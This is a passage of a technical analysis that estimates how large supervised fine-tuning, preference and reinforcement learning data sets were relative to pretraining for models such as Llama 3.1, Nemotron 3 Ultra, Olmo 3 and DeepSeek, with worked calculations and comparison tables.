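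Meta reported "over 10M human-annotated examples" in the April 2024 model card for the first Llama 3 models. The equivalent figure for Llama 2 was "over one million", and about 98% of those annotations were comparisons. If nearly all of the 10 million were also comparisons, and their lengths matched those published in July 2024, they held about 13 billion tokens, counting the conversation shared by the compared responses once. This is a rough upper figure, and both assumptions are uncertain.

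The SFT figures have the same gap. The paper breaks down the examples by type and gives an average length of 846.1 tokens, but the only count in the millions is for code: over 2.7 million synthetic examples. Fortunately, it also puts code at 14.89% of the SFT mix. If each of the 2.7 million appeared once in that mix, the whole set held

$$\frac{2.7 \text{ million}}{0.1489} \approx 18 \text{ million examples}$$

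or about 15 billion tokens.

That is reasonably close to the figure in Meta's model card for the July release, *Llama 3.1 8B* (2024), which lists over 25 million synthetic fine-tuning examples. At the average length, 25 million examples would contain 21 billion tokens. The two estimates put the SFT set at between 0.10% and 0.14% of pretraining data. Both may be off, because Meta repeated some sources in its mix and used only part of others, and the 25 million may include examples from several rounds.

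The length of training provides a partial check on the figure of 18 million examples. SFT for the largest models took 8,500 to 9,000 updates. To go through all the examples once in that many updates, Meta would have needed batches of about 2,000 examples, or 1.7 million tokens, which is plausible for a model whose pretraining batches reached 16 million tokens.

Long-context examples, such as questions about an entire document, made up only 0.11% of the examples in the set but about 5% of its tokens, at 38,000 tokens each. In an average example, 63% of the tokens belonged to the preceding conversation, which Meta excluded from the loss. That left between 6 and 8 billion tokens that the model learned to predict.

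Before post-training, Meta also trained the model on about 800 billion tokens to extend the length of text it could handle, and counts this as pretraining. Counting it as post-training would raise post-training's share from about 0.1% to more than 5%, although the data is ordinary long documents.

### How models came to write the SFT data

*Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), Meta's announcement of the July models, says that the "vast majority" of the SFT examples were synthetic. Human annotators contributed prompts and comparisons, and sometimes edited the better response in a pair, but earlier versions of Llama 3 generated most of the answers in the SFT set.

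The simplest method was rejection sampling, which Meta had also used for Llama 2. For each prompt written by an annotator, the model typically produced 10 to 30 answers and the reward model selected one. This gives only one new SFT example per human prompt, so it cannot account for tens of millions of examples. To get more examples, Meta had models write prompts as well.

To get varied coding problems, Meta gave Llama 3 random snippets of real code and asked it to write problems inspired by them. The model then wrote a solution and a set of tests for each problem. Ordinary software checked the solution for errors and ran the tests. If anything failed, the model received the error message and tried again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. Meta kept only the dialogues that passed every check, which left about a million.

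Checking the generated code by running it was essential. Smaller Llama models improved a good deal when trained on text from a larger one, but training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own unchecked output did not help and could make it worse. Running the code provides new information about which answers are right that is missing from the model's own output, because the result depends on something outside the model.

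About 1.2 million more code dialogues came from backtranslation. Llama 3 wrote an explanation of a piece of real code, then tried to recreate the code from the explanation alone. If the new version resembled the original, the explanation was probably accurate enough to use for training. Meta also translated programs from common languages into rarer ones, such as Python to PHP, and checked that the results ran.

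Meta used synthetic data to shape Llama 3's behavior as well as its skills. To train the model to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong, Meta took passages from the pretraining corpus, had the model write factual questions about them, and sampled several answers to each. When the answers were consistently detailed but wrong, Meta had the model write a refusal to use as the training example. This method needs no human demonstrations of honesty, and it can target the specific questions on which a given model makes things up. However, it relies on the model to check its own answers against the passage, and the model can make mistakes.

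*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the human-annotated share of SFT data only for languages other than English, where it was 2.4%. Data adapted from other language tasks made up 44.2% of that non-English data, translated reasoning problems 34.6%, and rejection-sampled data 18.8%.

Early rounds of model-written data had too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, so Meta wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. Meta also had models score each example for quality and difficulty, then deleted examples that were too similar to better ones. Without these deletions, a data set could grow by millions of examples without becoming much more varied.

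A count of the final SFT set also leaves out the tokens used to train a model that helped produce it. To obtain better code annotations, Meta branched off from the main pretraining run and trained a specialist on a further trillion tokens, mostly code. That is about fifty times the estimated size of the whole SFT set. The specialist produced some of the assistant's examples, but its training tokens don't count towards the assistant's post-training data.

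### Other models of 2024

Other developers also reached about a million SFT examples in 2024, and NVIDIA was the most specific about how much of its data people annotated. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), NVIDIA pretrained the model on 9 trillion tokens, then used about 800,000 coding examples and 200,000 general ones for SFT. Preference training used 160,000 examples in a DPO stage and 300,000 in a later stage that used a variant of DPO. People annotated only about 20,000 examples, half for SFT and half for preference training, and models generated more than 98% of the post-training data.

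*Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, so its post-training data can be compared with Meta's. The institute used 939,344 SFT examples, less than a twenty-fifth of the number on Meta's model card, and about 270,000 preference pairs for its 8-billion-parameter version. It still reported better average benchmark scores than Meta's own assistants of the same sizes. The same pretraining can evidently support post-training sets of very different sizes, so the ratio reflects a developer's choices as much as what the base model requires.

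Two Chinese developers reported similar amounts of SFT and pretraining data. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 18 trillion pretraining tokens, over a million SFT examples and about 150,000 preference pairs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens and 1.5 million SFT examples, on which DeepSeek trained the model twice. An earlier reasoning model generated the answers to mathematics and coding problems, while people checked model-written answers in areas such as creative writing. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took about 5,000 processor hours, roughly 0.2% of the 2.66 million used for pretraining.

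The last column of the table divides the number of SFT examples by the number of pretraining tokens, which doesn't require guessing how long the examples are. InstructGPT had 42 examples per billion pretraining tokens, Llama 2 had 14, and most of the 2024 models had between 50 and 110. Llama 3.1 is far above the rest, but its total may cover more than one round of training. Dashes mark missing figures.

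| Model or data set | Pretraining tokens | SFT examples | Comparisons | Human-written part | SFT examples per billion pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless (2022) | – | – | 162,000 | All labels | – |
| Anthropic, Constitutional AI (2022) | – | 1.0 million | 318,000 | 178,000 prompts; 135,000 comparison labels | – |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 2 trillion | 27,540 | 1.4 million (2.9 million with public sets) | All 27,540 demonstrations; labels on Meta's 1.4 million comparisons | 14 |
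| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | 9 trillion | 1.0 million | 160,000 and 300,000, in two stages | About 20,000 examples | 110 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 15.6 trillion | Over 25 million | – | Small minority of SFT examples | 1,600 |
| Tulu 3 (2024) | About 15 trillion (Llama 3.1 base) | 939,344 | About 270,000 (8B version) | – | 60 |
| Qwen2.5 (2024) | 18 trillion | Over 1 million | About 150,000 | – | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 14.8 trillion | 1.5 million | – | – | 100 |

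## What do the technical reports of 2025 and 2026 disclose?

The open reasoning models with the most detailed published figures used SFT data equal to 0.3% to 0.9% of their pretraining tokens, several times the 0.10% to 0.14% estimated for Llama 3.1. Their developers used fewer examples than Meta did, but the examples were much longer because they included the model's reasoning as well as its answer, and sometimes a full record of its tool use.

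For many other models, a pretraining total is easy to find but does not come with an SFT figure in the same unit.

### Nemotron 3 Ultra

NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, on 20 trillion tokens and then ran SFT in two stages. The main stage used 204,800 samples of 294,912 tokens each. A shorter stage followed, with 19,200 samples of 515,000 tokens and additional very long inputs. Together they come to

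$$204{,}800 \times 294{,}912 + 19{,}200 \times 515{,}000 \approx 70.3 \text{ billion tokens}$$

or 0.35% of the pretraining total, one token for every 285.

The calculation assumes that a "sample" is a packed sequence, which holds many conversations joined end to end. NVIDIA describes training on packed sequences "for 204,800 samples", which supports this reading. If a sample were one conversation, the whole of SFT would have used 224,000 conversations, but the data for work in a computer terminal alone contains about 370,000.

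Packing combines conversations into one sequence to avoid padding, which probably took up more than three-quarters of InstructGPT's SFT compute. NVIDIA's packing program keeps a limited number of partly filled sequences open and puts each new conversation where it leaves the least empty space. A conversation of 9,000 tokens would go into a sequence with room for 12,000 rather than one with room for 40,000. The program closes a sequence once it is nearly full. It never cuts a conversation short or splits it between sequences, and it keeps identical prompts out of the same sequence. Nearly every position holds real text, so multiplying the number of sequences by their length overstates the total number of tokens only slightly.

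The 70 billion tokens are tokens processed, and the number of unique tokens is probably lower, because the shorter stage added long inputs to the existing mixture and so must have repeated some of it. The number of tokens the model learned to predict is lower still. In multi-turn chats, for instance, NVIDIA trained the model only on the last response. Some earlier responses are deliberately mediocre, so that the model learns to answer well even after poor ones.

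NVIDIA planned to pretrain on more than 20 trillion tokens but cut the total to 20 trillion after training became unstable twice. It traced the first instability, at around 8 trillion tokens, to a loss of numerical precision, but never found the cause of the second, at around 16 trillion. It got past the second by going back to the 15-trillion-token checkpoint and starting the final reduction of the learning rate early. If the run had reached its planned length, the same SFT data would have been smaller relative to the pretraining data.

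The table lists the parts of the SFT data for which NVIDIA gives a count.

| Component | Examples | Models that helped write it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, with software tools | 1.8 million | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Mathematics, without tools | 1.9 million | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale |
| Competitive programming | 3.5 million | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Chip design | About 1.2 million | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B |
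| Terminal use | About 370,000 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Safety | About 135,000 | Riva Translate 4B (translations) |
| Programs for graphics processors | About 100,000 | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B |
| Web research | About 21,700 | GPT-OSS-120B |

These add up to about 9 million examples. The full set was larger, since it also included chat, science, mathematical proofs and repairs to real software. If training used each of the 9 million examples at least once, they averaged at most about 7,800 tokens, because the 70 billion tokens also included the uncounted examples.

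Other companies' models wrote most of the responses. DeepSeek's models solved the mathematics problems, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B solved the programming problems, and the Chinese model GLM-5 wrote the chat responses, with an NVIDIA reward model picking the best. Users of public chat services had written many of the opening prompts, and outside vendors helped assemble particularly hard research questions. For chip design, by contrast, the correct answers came from existing open-source designs, and the models wrote the specifications used as prompts.

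Safety examples make up about 1.5% of the 9 million. About 45,000 of them are original English examples, and the other 90,000 are translations into six languages. NVIDIA checked each translation by translating it back into English and comparing the result with the original. This check removed 10% to 15% of the examples in each language. The translations may help the model refuse the same request in Japanese or German, but they don't add new kinds of situations.

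Some of the data outside the safety component also shapes how a model behaves, and a count of examples labelled "safety" does not reflect how that data was selected. When NVIDIA collected records of models fixing software, it removed successful attempts that would have taught bad habits, such as using forbidden commands to fetch material from a code repository, never running the tests after an edit, or leaving debugging code in the finished work.

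### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI releases the data, code, and intermediate and final versions of its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 5.5 trillion for the 32-billion-parameter model. The smaller model made exactly one pass over the institute's data mix, and the larger one stopped before completing a pass. The mix repeats some of the higher-quality documents, so it contains somewhat fewer than 5.93 trillion unique tokens.

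The SFT set for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, has 2,268,468 examples, and the larger model's set has 2,253,916. Ettinger and colleagues trained each model for two epochs and give totals of 45.4 and 45.2 billion tokens for the two SFT runs. They do not specify whether these totals cover one epoch or both, so the number of unique tokens is uncertain by a factor of two.

The running time settles the matter fairly well. In pretraining, each processor handled 1,960 tokens per second for the larger model. Its SFT runs each used 256 processors for 36 hours, which at that speed would be enough for

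$$256 \times 1{,}960 \times 36 \times 3{,}600 \approx 65 \text{ billion tokens}$$

The run could easily have processed 45.2 billion tokens in total. If that figure covered only one of the two epochs, the run would have had to process 90.4 billion tokens, at a rate almost 40% faster than in pretraining, even though the sequences were four times as long. The published totals therefore almost certainly include both epochs, which means there were about 22.7 billion unique tokens for the smaller model and 22.6 billion for the larger.

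The SFT share is then 0.77% by tokens processed and 0.38% by unique tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.82% and 0.41% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The share by computing time is similar, although the token and computing-time shares differed for InstructGPT. One SFT run of the larger model took about 9,200 processor-hours, or 0.94% of the roughly 977,000 used for its pretraining.

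Ettinger and colleagues trained several copies of the larger model on the same SFT data at different learning rates, then averaged the parameters of two of them. Counting the tokens processed in both runs would double the share to 1.6%, although the second run added no new text. The institute also averaged the parameters from two parallel mid-training runs of 100 billion tokens.

Mathematics and code make up most of the set for the smaller model, with about 858,000 and 669,000 examples. Safety and ordinary chat each have about 90,000, or 4%. Models again wrote the responses. Alibaba's QwQ-32B answered most of the mathematics, code and precise-instruction prompts, and DeepSeek-R1 answered the chat and safety prompts.

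There are far fewer distinct problems than examples. The largest component has 753,000 mathematics examples, in which the institute kept the sixteen-fold repetition of an earlier public data set. Each problem appears up to sixteen times with a different worked solution, so the component may contain only about 47,000 problems. The coding problems also have up to sixteen solutions each. Counting unique tokens does not reveal this repetition, because every solution is new text.

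After SFT, the institute trained the smaller model on 150,000 preference pairs and the larger one on 200,000. Responses for the smaller model were limited to 16,000 tokens each, so its pairs held at most about 5 billion tokens, a ninth of the SFT total. Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on answers from a strong model, Qwen 3 32B, made Olmo worse. Olmo improved when they paired the same kind of answer with one from a much weaker model and trained it to prefer the better one. The value of a given amount of text can therefore depend on the training method.

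Secondary sources don't always distinguish between these stages. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens as the total for all of Olmo 3's post-training, including reinforcement learning. According to the institute, that figure covers only the reasoning models' SFT.

### Why the examples became longer

InstructGPT's SFT examples averaged about 450 tokens, counting both the prompt and the response, and Llama 3's averaged 846. In Olmo 3 Think's set, the average is

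$$\frac{45.4 \text{ billion}}{2 \times 2{,}268{,}468} \approx 10{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without visible reasoning, shows that this growth comes mainly from the reasoning. Its SFT run processed 3.4 billion tokens over two epochs, so the set holds about 1.7 billion. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which reused this data for experiments on other models, counted 1,923,659 examples in it after some filtering. The average example is therefore at most about 900 tokens long, close to Llama 3's average. The two Olmo sets have similar numbers of examples, but those in the reasoning set are on average more than eleven times as long.

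A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. For a short algebra problem, the model may try a substitution, notice an error, start again and check the result with numbers before giving a one-line answer. Another model then learns to imitate the whole response, including the trace. Ettinger and colleagues lengthened some traces. The public data they started from had a limit of 16,000 tokens, which cut off some solutions. They had QwQ-32B solve those problems again with a limit of 32,000 tokens and discarded any solution that was still unfinished.

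Longer reasoning traces also increase the share of each example that the model learns to predict, which is the response. InstructGPT's responses averaged 44 tokens, about a tenth of each example. A reasoning example usually has a short prompt, so nearly all of its text is response. The average response may therefore have grown about two-hundredfold, while the whole example grew about twentyfold.

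Tool use also lengthens examples, because an agent's record alternates between the commands the model issues and their results, including every file it opens and every web page it reads. Some of the research questions in NVIDIA's data need 50 to 100 searches. The model did not write the pages those searches return, and if a developer leaves them out of the loss, as is usual for prompts, it would train on only a small part of a very long example.

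NVIDIA also included inputs of up to 512,000 tokens, on tasks such as reasoning across several documents and answering questions about large tables. An input of the maximum length has as many tokens as fifty of Olmo's reasoning examples, so even a few add a lot to the token count.

Developers sometimes shorten their examples deliberately. NVIDIA truncated some reasoning traces at random lengths but left the final answers unchanged, to teach the model to answer within a limited reasoning budget. NVIDIA also used GPT-OSS-120B to generate shorter traces for a medium-effort setting.

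Safety examples have also grown longer. A refusal example used to need only a sentence or two. In NVIDIA's safety data, the response includes a reasoning trace that goes through the safety guidelines before the decision, and DeepSeek-R1 generated similar traces for Olmo's safety prompts. A model could learn more from these examples than from bare refusals, because they give reasons for the decision that may also apply in other cases.

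The tool-use data for Olmo 3 Instruct combines real and simulated records. The institute collected about 29,000 records of models using real search tools. These often involve several steps but cover only 11 functions. It generated another 200,000 records by having models simulate the user, the tools and the assistant, and these cover 42,600 functions. Ettinger and colleagues used both because the real records contain harder sequences of steps and the simulated ones prepare the model for tools it has never seen.

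Olmo 3 Instruct's own SFT tokens equal about 0.06% of its pretraining tokens, a lower share than Llama 3.1's. But in a test on an intermediate version, training on the reasoning data before the Instruct data raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8. A model trained in that order has processed 48.8 billion SFT tokens in total, or 0.82% of its pretraining tokens, even though its answers show no reasoning.

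### Where mid-training goes in the count

SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, has 37.5 billion unique post-training tokens, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. That is 0.47% of the 8 trillion tokens used in its first stage of pretraining. The later stages, which the paper groups together as mid-training, used another 3.2 trillion tokens. The ratio of post-training to pretraining data falls to 0.33% if these tokens are counted as pretraining and rises to about 40% if they are counted as post-training.

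Other models vary widely in how much training lies between pretraining and post-training. Olmo 3's smaller model had 100 billion tokens of mid-training and 50 billion of long-context training, together equal to 2.5% of its pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues report that K2-V2, a fully open model with 70 billion parameters, had 12.3 trillion tokens of pretraining and 2.7 trillion in later stages, or 22% as many. Nemotron 3 Ultra's only such stage is a long-context phase of 33 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of its pretraining.

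Much of this variation comes from how developers label the stages of training. NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens, drawing the last 5 trillion from a mixture that favoured quality over diversity. Another developer might well have called that last stage mid-training, in which case the SFT data would equal 0.47% of the pretraining data instead of 0.35%.

The learning-rate schedule gives some reason to exclude mid-training from the post-training total. In *GLM-5* (2026), the learning rate falls to 0.00004 by the end of pretraining, and mid-training starts at that rate and lowers it steadily to 0.00001. In this respect, mid-training continues pretraining. The schedule doesn't show what the data contains, though, and developers now put instructions and agent records into mid-training too.

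### Pretraining totals without a matching SFT figure

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports pretraining the smaller of its two models on 32 trillion tokens and the larger on 33 trillion, more than twice the 14.8 trillion used for DeepSeek-V3. Its overview of post-training describes the SFT data as high-quality and specific to each domain but does not give the amount.

A single SFT figure for this model would be hard to interpret, because DeepSeek trained a separate expert for each domain, such as mathematics or agent work, and then distilled the experts into one model. Each expert went through SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Adding up the experts' data would give the total DeepSeek used, which could be far more than any one model processed.

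Ettinger and colleagues note that Olmo 3 used roughly a sixth as many pretraining tokens as Qwen 3, which implies about 35 trillion for Qwen 3. The pretraining totals of recent open models therefore differ by a factor of about six. An SFT run the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra's would be 1.3% of the larger Olmo 3 model's pretraining but 0.2% of DeepSeek-V4's.

Most of the other totals fall between these extremes. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Korean company Upstage, gives about 19.7 trillion tokens. Upstage generated 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and synthetic data reached 64% of the mixture in later phases. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from another Korean developer, SK Telecom, gives about 8.2 trillion. The report on its predecessor, *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), divides the SFT data into reasoning and non-reasoning sets and breaks each down by domain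 in percentages. Unlike Meta's report on Llama 3, it gives no absolute count from which to calculate the total size of the SFT data.

Even the pretraining totals are not strictly comparable across models. *Motif 3* (2026) reports about 12.5 trillion tokens, counted with the model's own tokenizer. A tokenizer that fits more text into each token produces a lower count for the same corpus. About 70% of Motif 3's corpus came from data that NVIDIA had released, so token counts for two models can cover much of the same text but be in slightly different units. This matters less when comparing pretraining and post-training data within a single model, because the same tokenizer normally applies to both.

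The size of a corpus can also differ from the number of tokens used in training. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus with a target size of about 20 trillion tokens for the first phase of pretraining a Japanese model. The developers switched to an updated corpus partway through, so this figure is not a count of the tokens processed.

Pretraining tokens are harder to count when a model starts from an earlier one. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 12 trillion tokens, but Upstage initialized the model with the compatible parts of Solar Open, which had already been pretrained. The 12 trillion therefore understates the data that went into the model. Adding Solar Open's pretraining tokens brings the total to nearly 32 trillion, but this ignores whatever the transfer lost. The 12 trillion also includes 1 trillion repeated tokens, which came from a stricter selection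 of text already in the corpus.

The effect is larger for Nemotron 3.5 Super, which NVIDIA built on Nemotron 3 Super. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) lists 1 trillion tokens of distillation from a larger base model, 100 billion of further pretraining with some text in Indian languages, and about 109 billion for long inputs and software engineering. If its SFT had been the same size as Nemotron 3 Ultra's, it would come to 5.8% of these 1.2 trillion new tokens. That share would leave out most of the model's pretraining, which took place under an earlier name.

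The size of a data release does not always indicate how much data its developer trained on. In the same project, NVIDIA generated about 2.83 trillion tokens of text in 22 Indian languages for other developers to use, but its own further pretraining included only about 10 billion tokens of Indian-language text, some of it natural rather than synthetic.

*What Carries Forward?* (2026) audits 41 models from 17 families against 24 indicators of openness about pretraining, and deliberately leaves out what developers disclose about fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It can therefore show whether developers document the amount of pretraining data well, but not whether they do so for post-training data.

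In the table, an asterisk marks a computed figure. The last two columns are based on tokens processed unless marked as unique, and SmolLM3's figures cover all of its post-training. Rows with dashes in those columns are included only to compare pretraining sizes.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Mid-training and long-context tokens | SFT examples | SFT tokens | SFT share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
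| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 20 trillion | 33 billion | Over 9 million* | 70 billion* | 0.35%* |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion* | 2,268,468 | 45.4 billion; 22.7 billion unique* | 0.77%*; 0.38% unique* |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 5.5 trillion | 300 billion*, including two parallel runs | 2,253,916 | 45.2 billion; 22.6 billion unique* | 0.82%*; 0.41% unique* |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, own SFT data only | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion* | At least 1,923,659 | 3.4 billion; 1.7 billion unique* | 0.06%*; 0.03% unique* |
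| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | – | 37.5 billion unique | 0.47% unique* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 trillion | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen 3 | About 35 trillion* | – | – | – | – |
| Solar Open | 19.7 trillion | – | – | – | – |
| Motif 3 | 12.5 trillion | – | – | – | – |
| K2-V2 | 12.3 trillion | 2.7 trillion* | – | – | – |
| Solar Open 2 | 11 trillion*, after weight transfer | 0.9 trillion | – | – | – |
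| A.X K2 | 8.2 trillion | – | – | – | – |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 1.1 trillion*, added to an earlier model | 109 billion* | – | – | – |

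## How should reinforcement learning data be counted?

Reinforcement learning has no single data size, because the developer stores only prompts and a way to score the model's responses, and the model writes most of the text during training. A few thousand prompts can produce billions of tokens. The number of prompts better indicates how varied the training was, while the number of tokens better indicates how much text the model processed. Neither measures how much the model learned from its scores, since a rollout of 10,000 tokens may receive only a pass or a fail.

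### What developers store

Some of the stored sets are very small. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 3,995 prompts for the model's main stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning. NVIDIA used about 3,500 prompts to improve a specialist competitive-programming model, which gained 2.4 points on a coding benchmark and later served as one of the teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. *Nemotron 3 Labs Ultra Math RL*, the model card of a mathematics model, lists 9,597 proof-writing prompts that take up 50 megabytes, or about 13 million tokens at roughly four bytes per token.

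Other developers store far more. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports 85,000 prompts for agent tasks across more than 1,800 environments, and Ettinger and colleagues used 104,869 prompts for Olmo 3 Think. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a set of more than 5 million science, mathematics and programming problems extracted from sources such as textbooks, academic papers and competition archives. The hardest subset contains over 550,000.

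Olmo 3 Think's prompts are split fairly evenly among mathematics (30,186), following precise instructions (30,186), coding (23,110) and general chat (21,387). There is no safety category, although about 6% of the prompts in the larger model's preference data came from safety sets.

A mathematics problem is stored as a question and its correct answer, but an agent task needs much more. Each of the 7,816 tasks in NVIDIA's software-engineering set needs its own container image, a packaged copy of a program's code with everything required to run it. The model attempts a repair inside the container, and hidden tests are run to check whether it worked. For 7,610 of the tasks, NVIDIA's build process first applies a known correct repair and checks that the tests give the expected results. A token count of the prompts would miss nearly all of this material.

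Counting only the prompts would also leave out the reward model. NVIDIA trained a 550-billion-parameter reward model from Ultra's SFT version and used it to score Ultra's chat responses. What the reward model had learned about good answers could influence Ultra through those scores without adding any tokens to the prompt set.

### From prompts to tokens

The amount of text in a run follows from four numbers:

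$$T_{\text{RL}} = S \times P \times G \times \bar{L}$$

Here $S$ is the number of steps, $P$ the number of prompts per step, $G$ the number of rollouts per prompt and $\bar{L}$ the mean length of a rollout in tokens. A step is one round in which the model answers a batch of prompts and then learns from the scores.

For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues give a mean length of more than 10,000 tokens. An independent developer, LukasHug, in *Olmo 3.1 7B Think*, lists the default settings as 64 prompts per step with 8 rollouts each. LukasHug trained the finished model for another 1,850 steps and gives the new total as 3,350, which implies 1,500 steps in the original run. The original run therefore processed about

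$$1{,}500 \times 64 \times 8 \times 10{,}000 \approx 7.7 \text{ billion tokens}$$

or 0.13% of the pretraining total and about a sixth of the tokens in the model's SFT run. This is a low estimate, because the mean was above 10,000. The limit of 32,768 tokens per rollout gives a ceiling of 25 billion. InstructGPT's 256,000 episodes had a ceiling of 256 million tokens, so Olmo's run had three times as many rollouts but at least thirty times as much text.

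LukasHug's extra training reused the original run's prompts, so it added no new tasks. If the mean length stayed at 10,000 tokens, it raised the total from 7.7 billion to about 17 billion tokens. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) similarly made its own Olmo 3.1 Think 32B in December 2025 by greatly extending an earlier reinforcement learning run.

A smaller experiment shows more clearly the difference between counting prompts and counting generated tokens. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes post-training OLMo 2 1B, a model with one billion parameters, in which two stages of reinforcement learning had 29,689 and 7,499 prompts. Each stage ran for 2,604 steps, with 48 prompts per step, 16 responses per prompt and at most 2,048 tokens per response, so it generated about 2 million responses and up to 4.1 billion tokens. The average prompt was used about four times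 in the first stage and seventeen times in the second. The two stages could therefore have generated the same number of tokens, even though the first had about four times as many prompts.

### Does a batch of 8,192 mean prompts or rollouts?

NVIDIA's training guide for Nemotron 3 Ultra lists 512 prompts per batch with 16 rollouts each, so the model's batch size of 8,192 counts rollouts. The technical report's wording, "global batch size of 8192, with each sample generating 16 rollouts", could be misread as 8,192 prompts and 131,072 rollouts per step, which would overstate both by a factor of sixteen. Other NVIDIA runs also count batch size in rollouts. One of Ultra's teachers had 128 prompts in a batch of 2,048, and NVIDIA's *Multi-Environment RLVR (Stages 1.1–1.3)* lists 256 prompts in a batch of 4,096 for the smaller Nemotron 3 Super.

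The guide also supplies the step count that the formula needs. Training runs for about 128 steps with sequences of up to 49,152 tokens, then for about 50 more with sequences of up to 65,536. These limits include the prompt. A single step can therefore process at most 403 million tokens in the first phase and 537 million in the second, and the whole run at most

$$8{,}192 \times (128 \times 49{,}152 + 50 \times 65{,}536) \approx 78 \text{ billion tokens}$$

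That is 0.39% of pretraining, slightly more than the 70 billion tokens of SFT. Taking the batch size to mean prompts would instead give 1.25 trillion tokens, or 6% of pretraining.

The real total is probably well below 78 billion tokens. Olmo's rollouts averaged a little under a third of their maximum length. If Ultra's did too, they totaled about 24 billion tokens, or 0.12% of pretraining, which is very close to Olmo's share.

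The original run may not have had exactly these step counts. NVIDIA describes the guide as a representative single pass, not a full replication of Ultra's training, which involved more than ten teachers and two rounds of distillation. The teachers' own runs could be large. The guide allows four passes over the software-engineering tasks, with 16 rollouts per task and up to 196,608 tokens per rollout. This comes to about 500,000 rollouts and at most 98 billion tokens, more than for Ultra's own reinforcement learning.

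The table compares the runs for which all the necessary settings are available. An asterisk marks a computed figure.

| Run | Stored prompts | Rollouts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 104,869 | 768,000* | About 7.7 billion* |
| The same model after LukasHug's extension | 104,869 | 1.7 million* | About 17 billion* |
| OLMo 2 1B experiment, first stage | 29,689 | 2.0 million* | Up to 4.1 billion* |
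| OLMo 2 1B experiment, second stage | 7,499 | 2.0 million* | Up to 4.1 billion* |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, before distillation | – | 1.5 million* | Up to 78 billion* |

### Rollouts that never reach training

The formula counts the rollouts in the training batches, but models generate many more. Most current methods score each rollout relative to the others for the same prompt. In the simplest version, used for Olmo 3, the rollout's advantage is its own score minus the group's average:

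$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Training makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if its advantage is negative. If all eight attempts at a problem pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Ettinger and colleagues removed such groups of attempts and generated others to fill the batch. Before the smaller model's run, they had also sampled eight answers to every prompt and dropped the prompts that the model already solved more than 62.5% of the time.

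Microsoft AI filtered its problems more aggressively. Its model first made 16 attempts at a problem. If none succeeded, or 13 or more did, the problem was too hard or too easy and Microsoft AI discarded those 16 rollouts. Otherwise the model went on to 128 attempts, and the group entered training only if between 10% and 80% of them succeeded. Microsoft AI also discarded rollouts when the model had changed too much since generating them.

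Microsoft AI's reinforcement learning run was probably much larger than Olmo's. The company raised the limit on rollout length in stages from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 and trained for thousands of steps, with 7,040 packed sequences in a batch. If each packed sequence was as long as the limit, a full batch in the last stage held about 0.9 billion tokens. A thousand such batches would equal 3% of the model's 30 trillion pretraining tokens, though batches in the earlier stages were presumably much smaller.

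Some of the generated text counts twice, first as a product of reinforcement learning and then as SFT data. When a run became unstable, or when a better base model was ready, Microsoft AI fine-tuned a fresh model on rollouts saved from the earlier run and then resumed reinforcement learning. About a million of these rollouts were enough to match the old model's performance. For a fixed number of tokens, rollouts from more prompts were more useful than additional rollouts from the same prompts.

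### Compute

DeepSeek reports that the compute budget for post-training V3.2 was more than 10% of the pretraining cost, far above any of the token shares calculated here. Both kinds of figure can be right because generating text takes a lot of machine time. By the usual count of operations, generating a token takes a third as much compute as learning from it, but a model has to generate tokens one after another, which uses processors inefficiently. NVIDIA's default setup for Ultra assigns 172 machines to generation and 64 to training. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that Olmo 3 used about 14 times as much compute for generation as for training in the smaller model and about 5 times as much in the larger one. (The larger model had 20 machines generating and 8 training, and the 8 were idle three-quarters of the time, so the ratio may have been closer to 10.) Better software later cut a repeat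 of the smaller model's run from 15 days to 6, with similar results. A compute share therefore depends on how efficiently the developer generates text as well as how much text is generated.

### How much can a model learn from one score?

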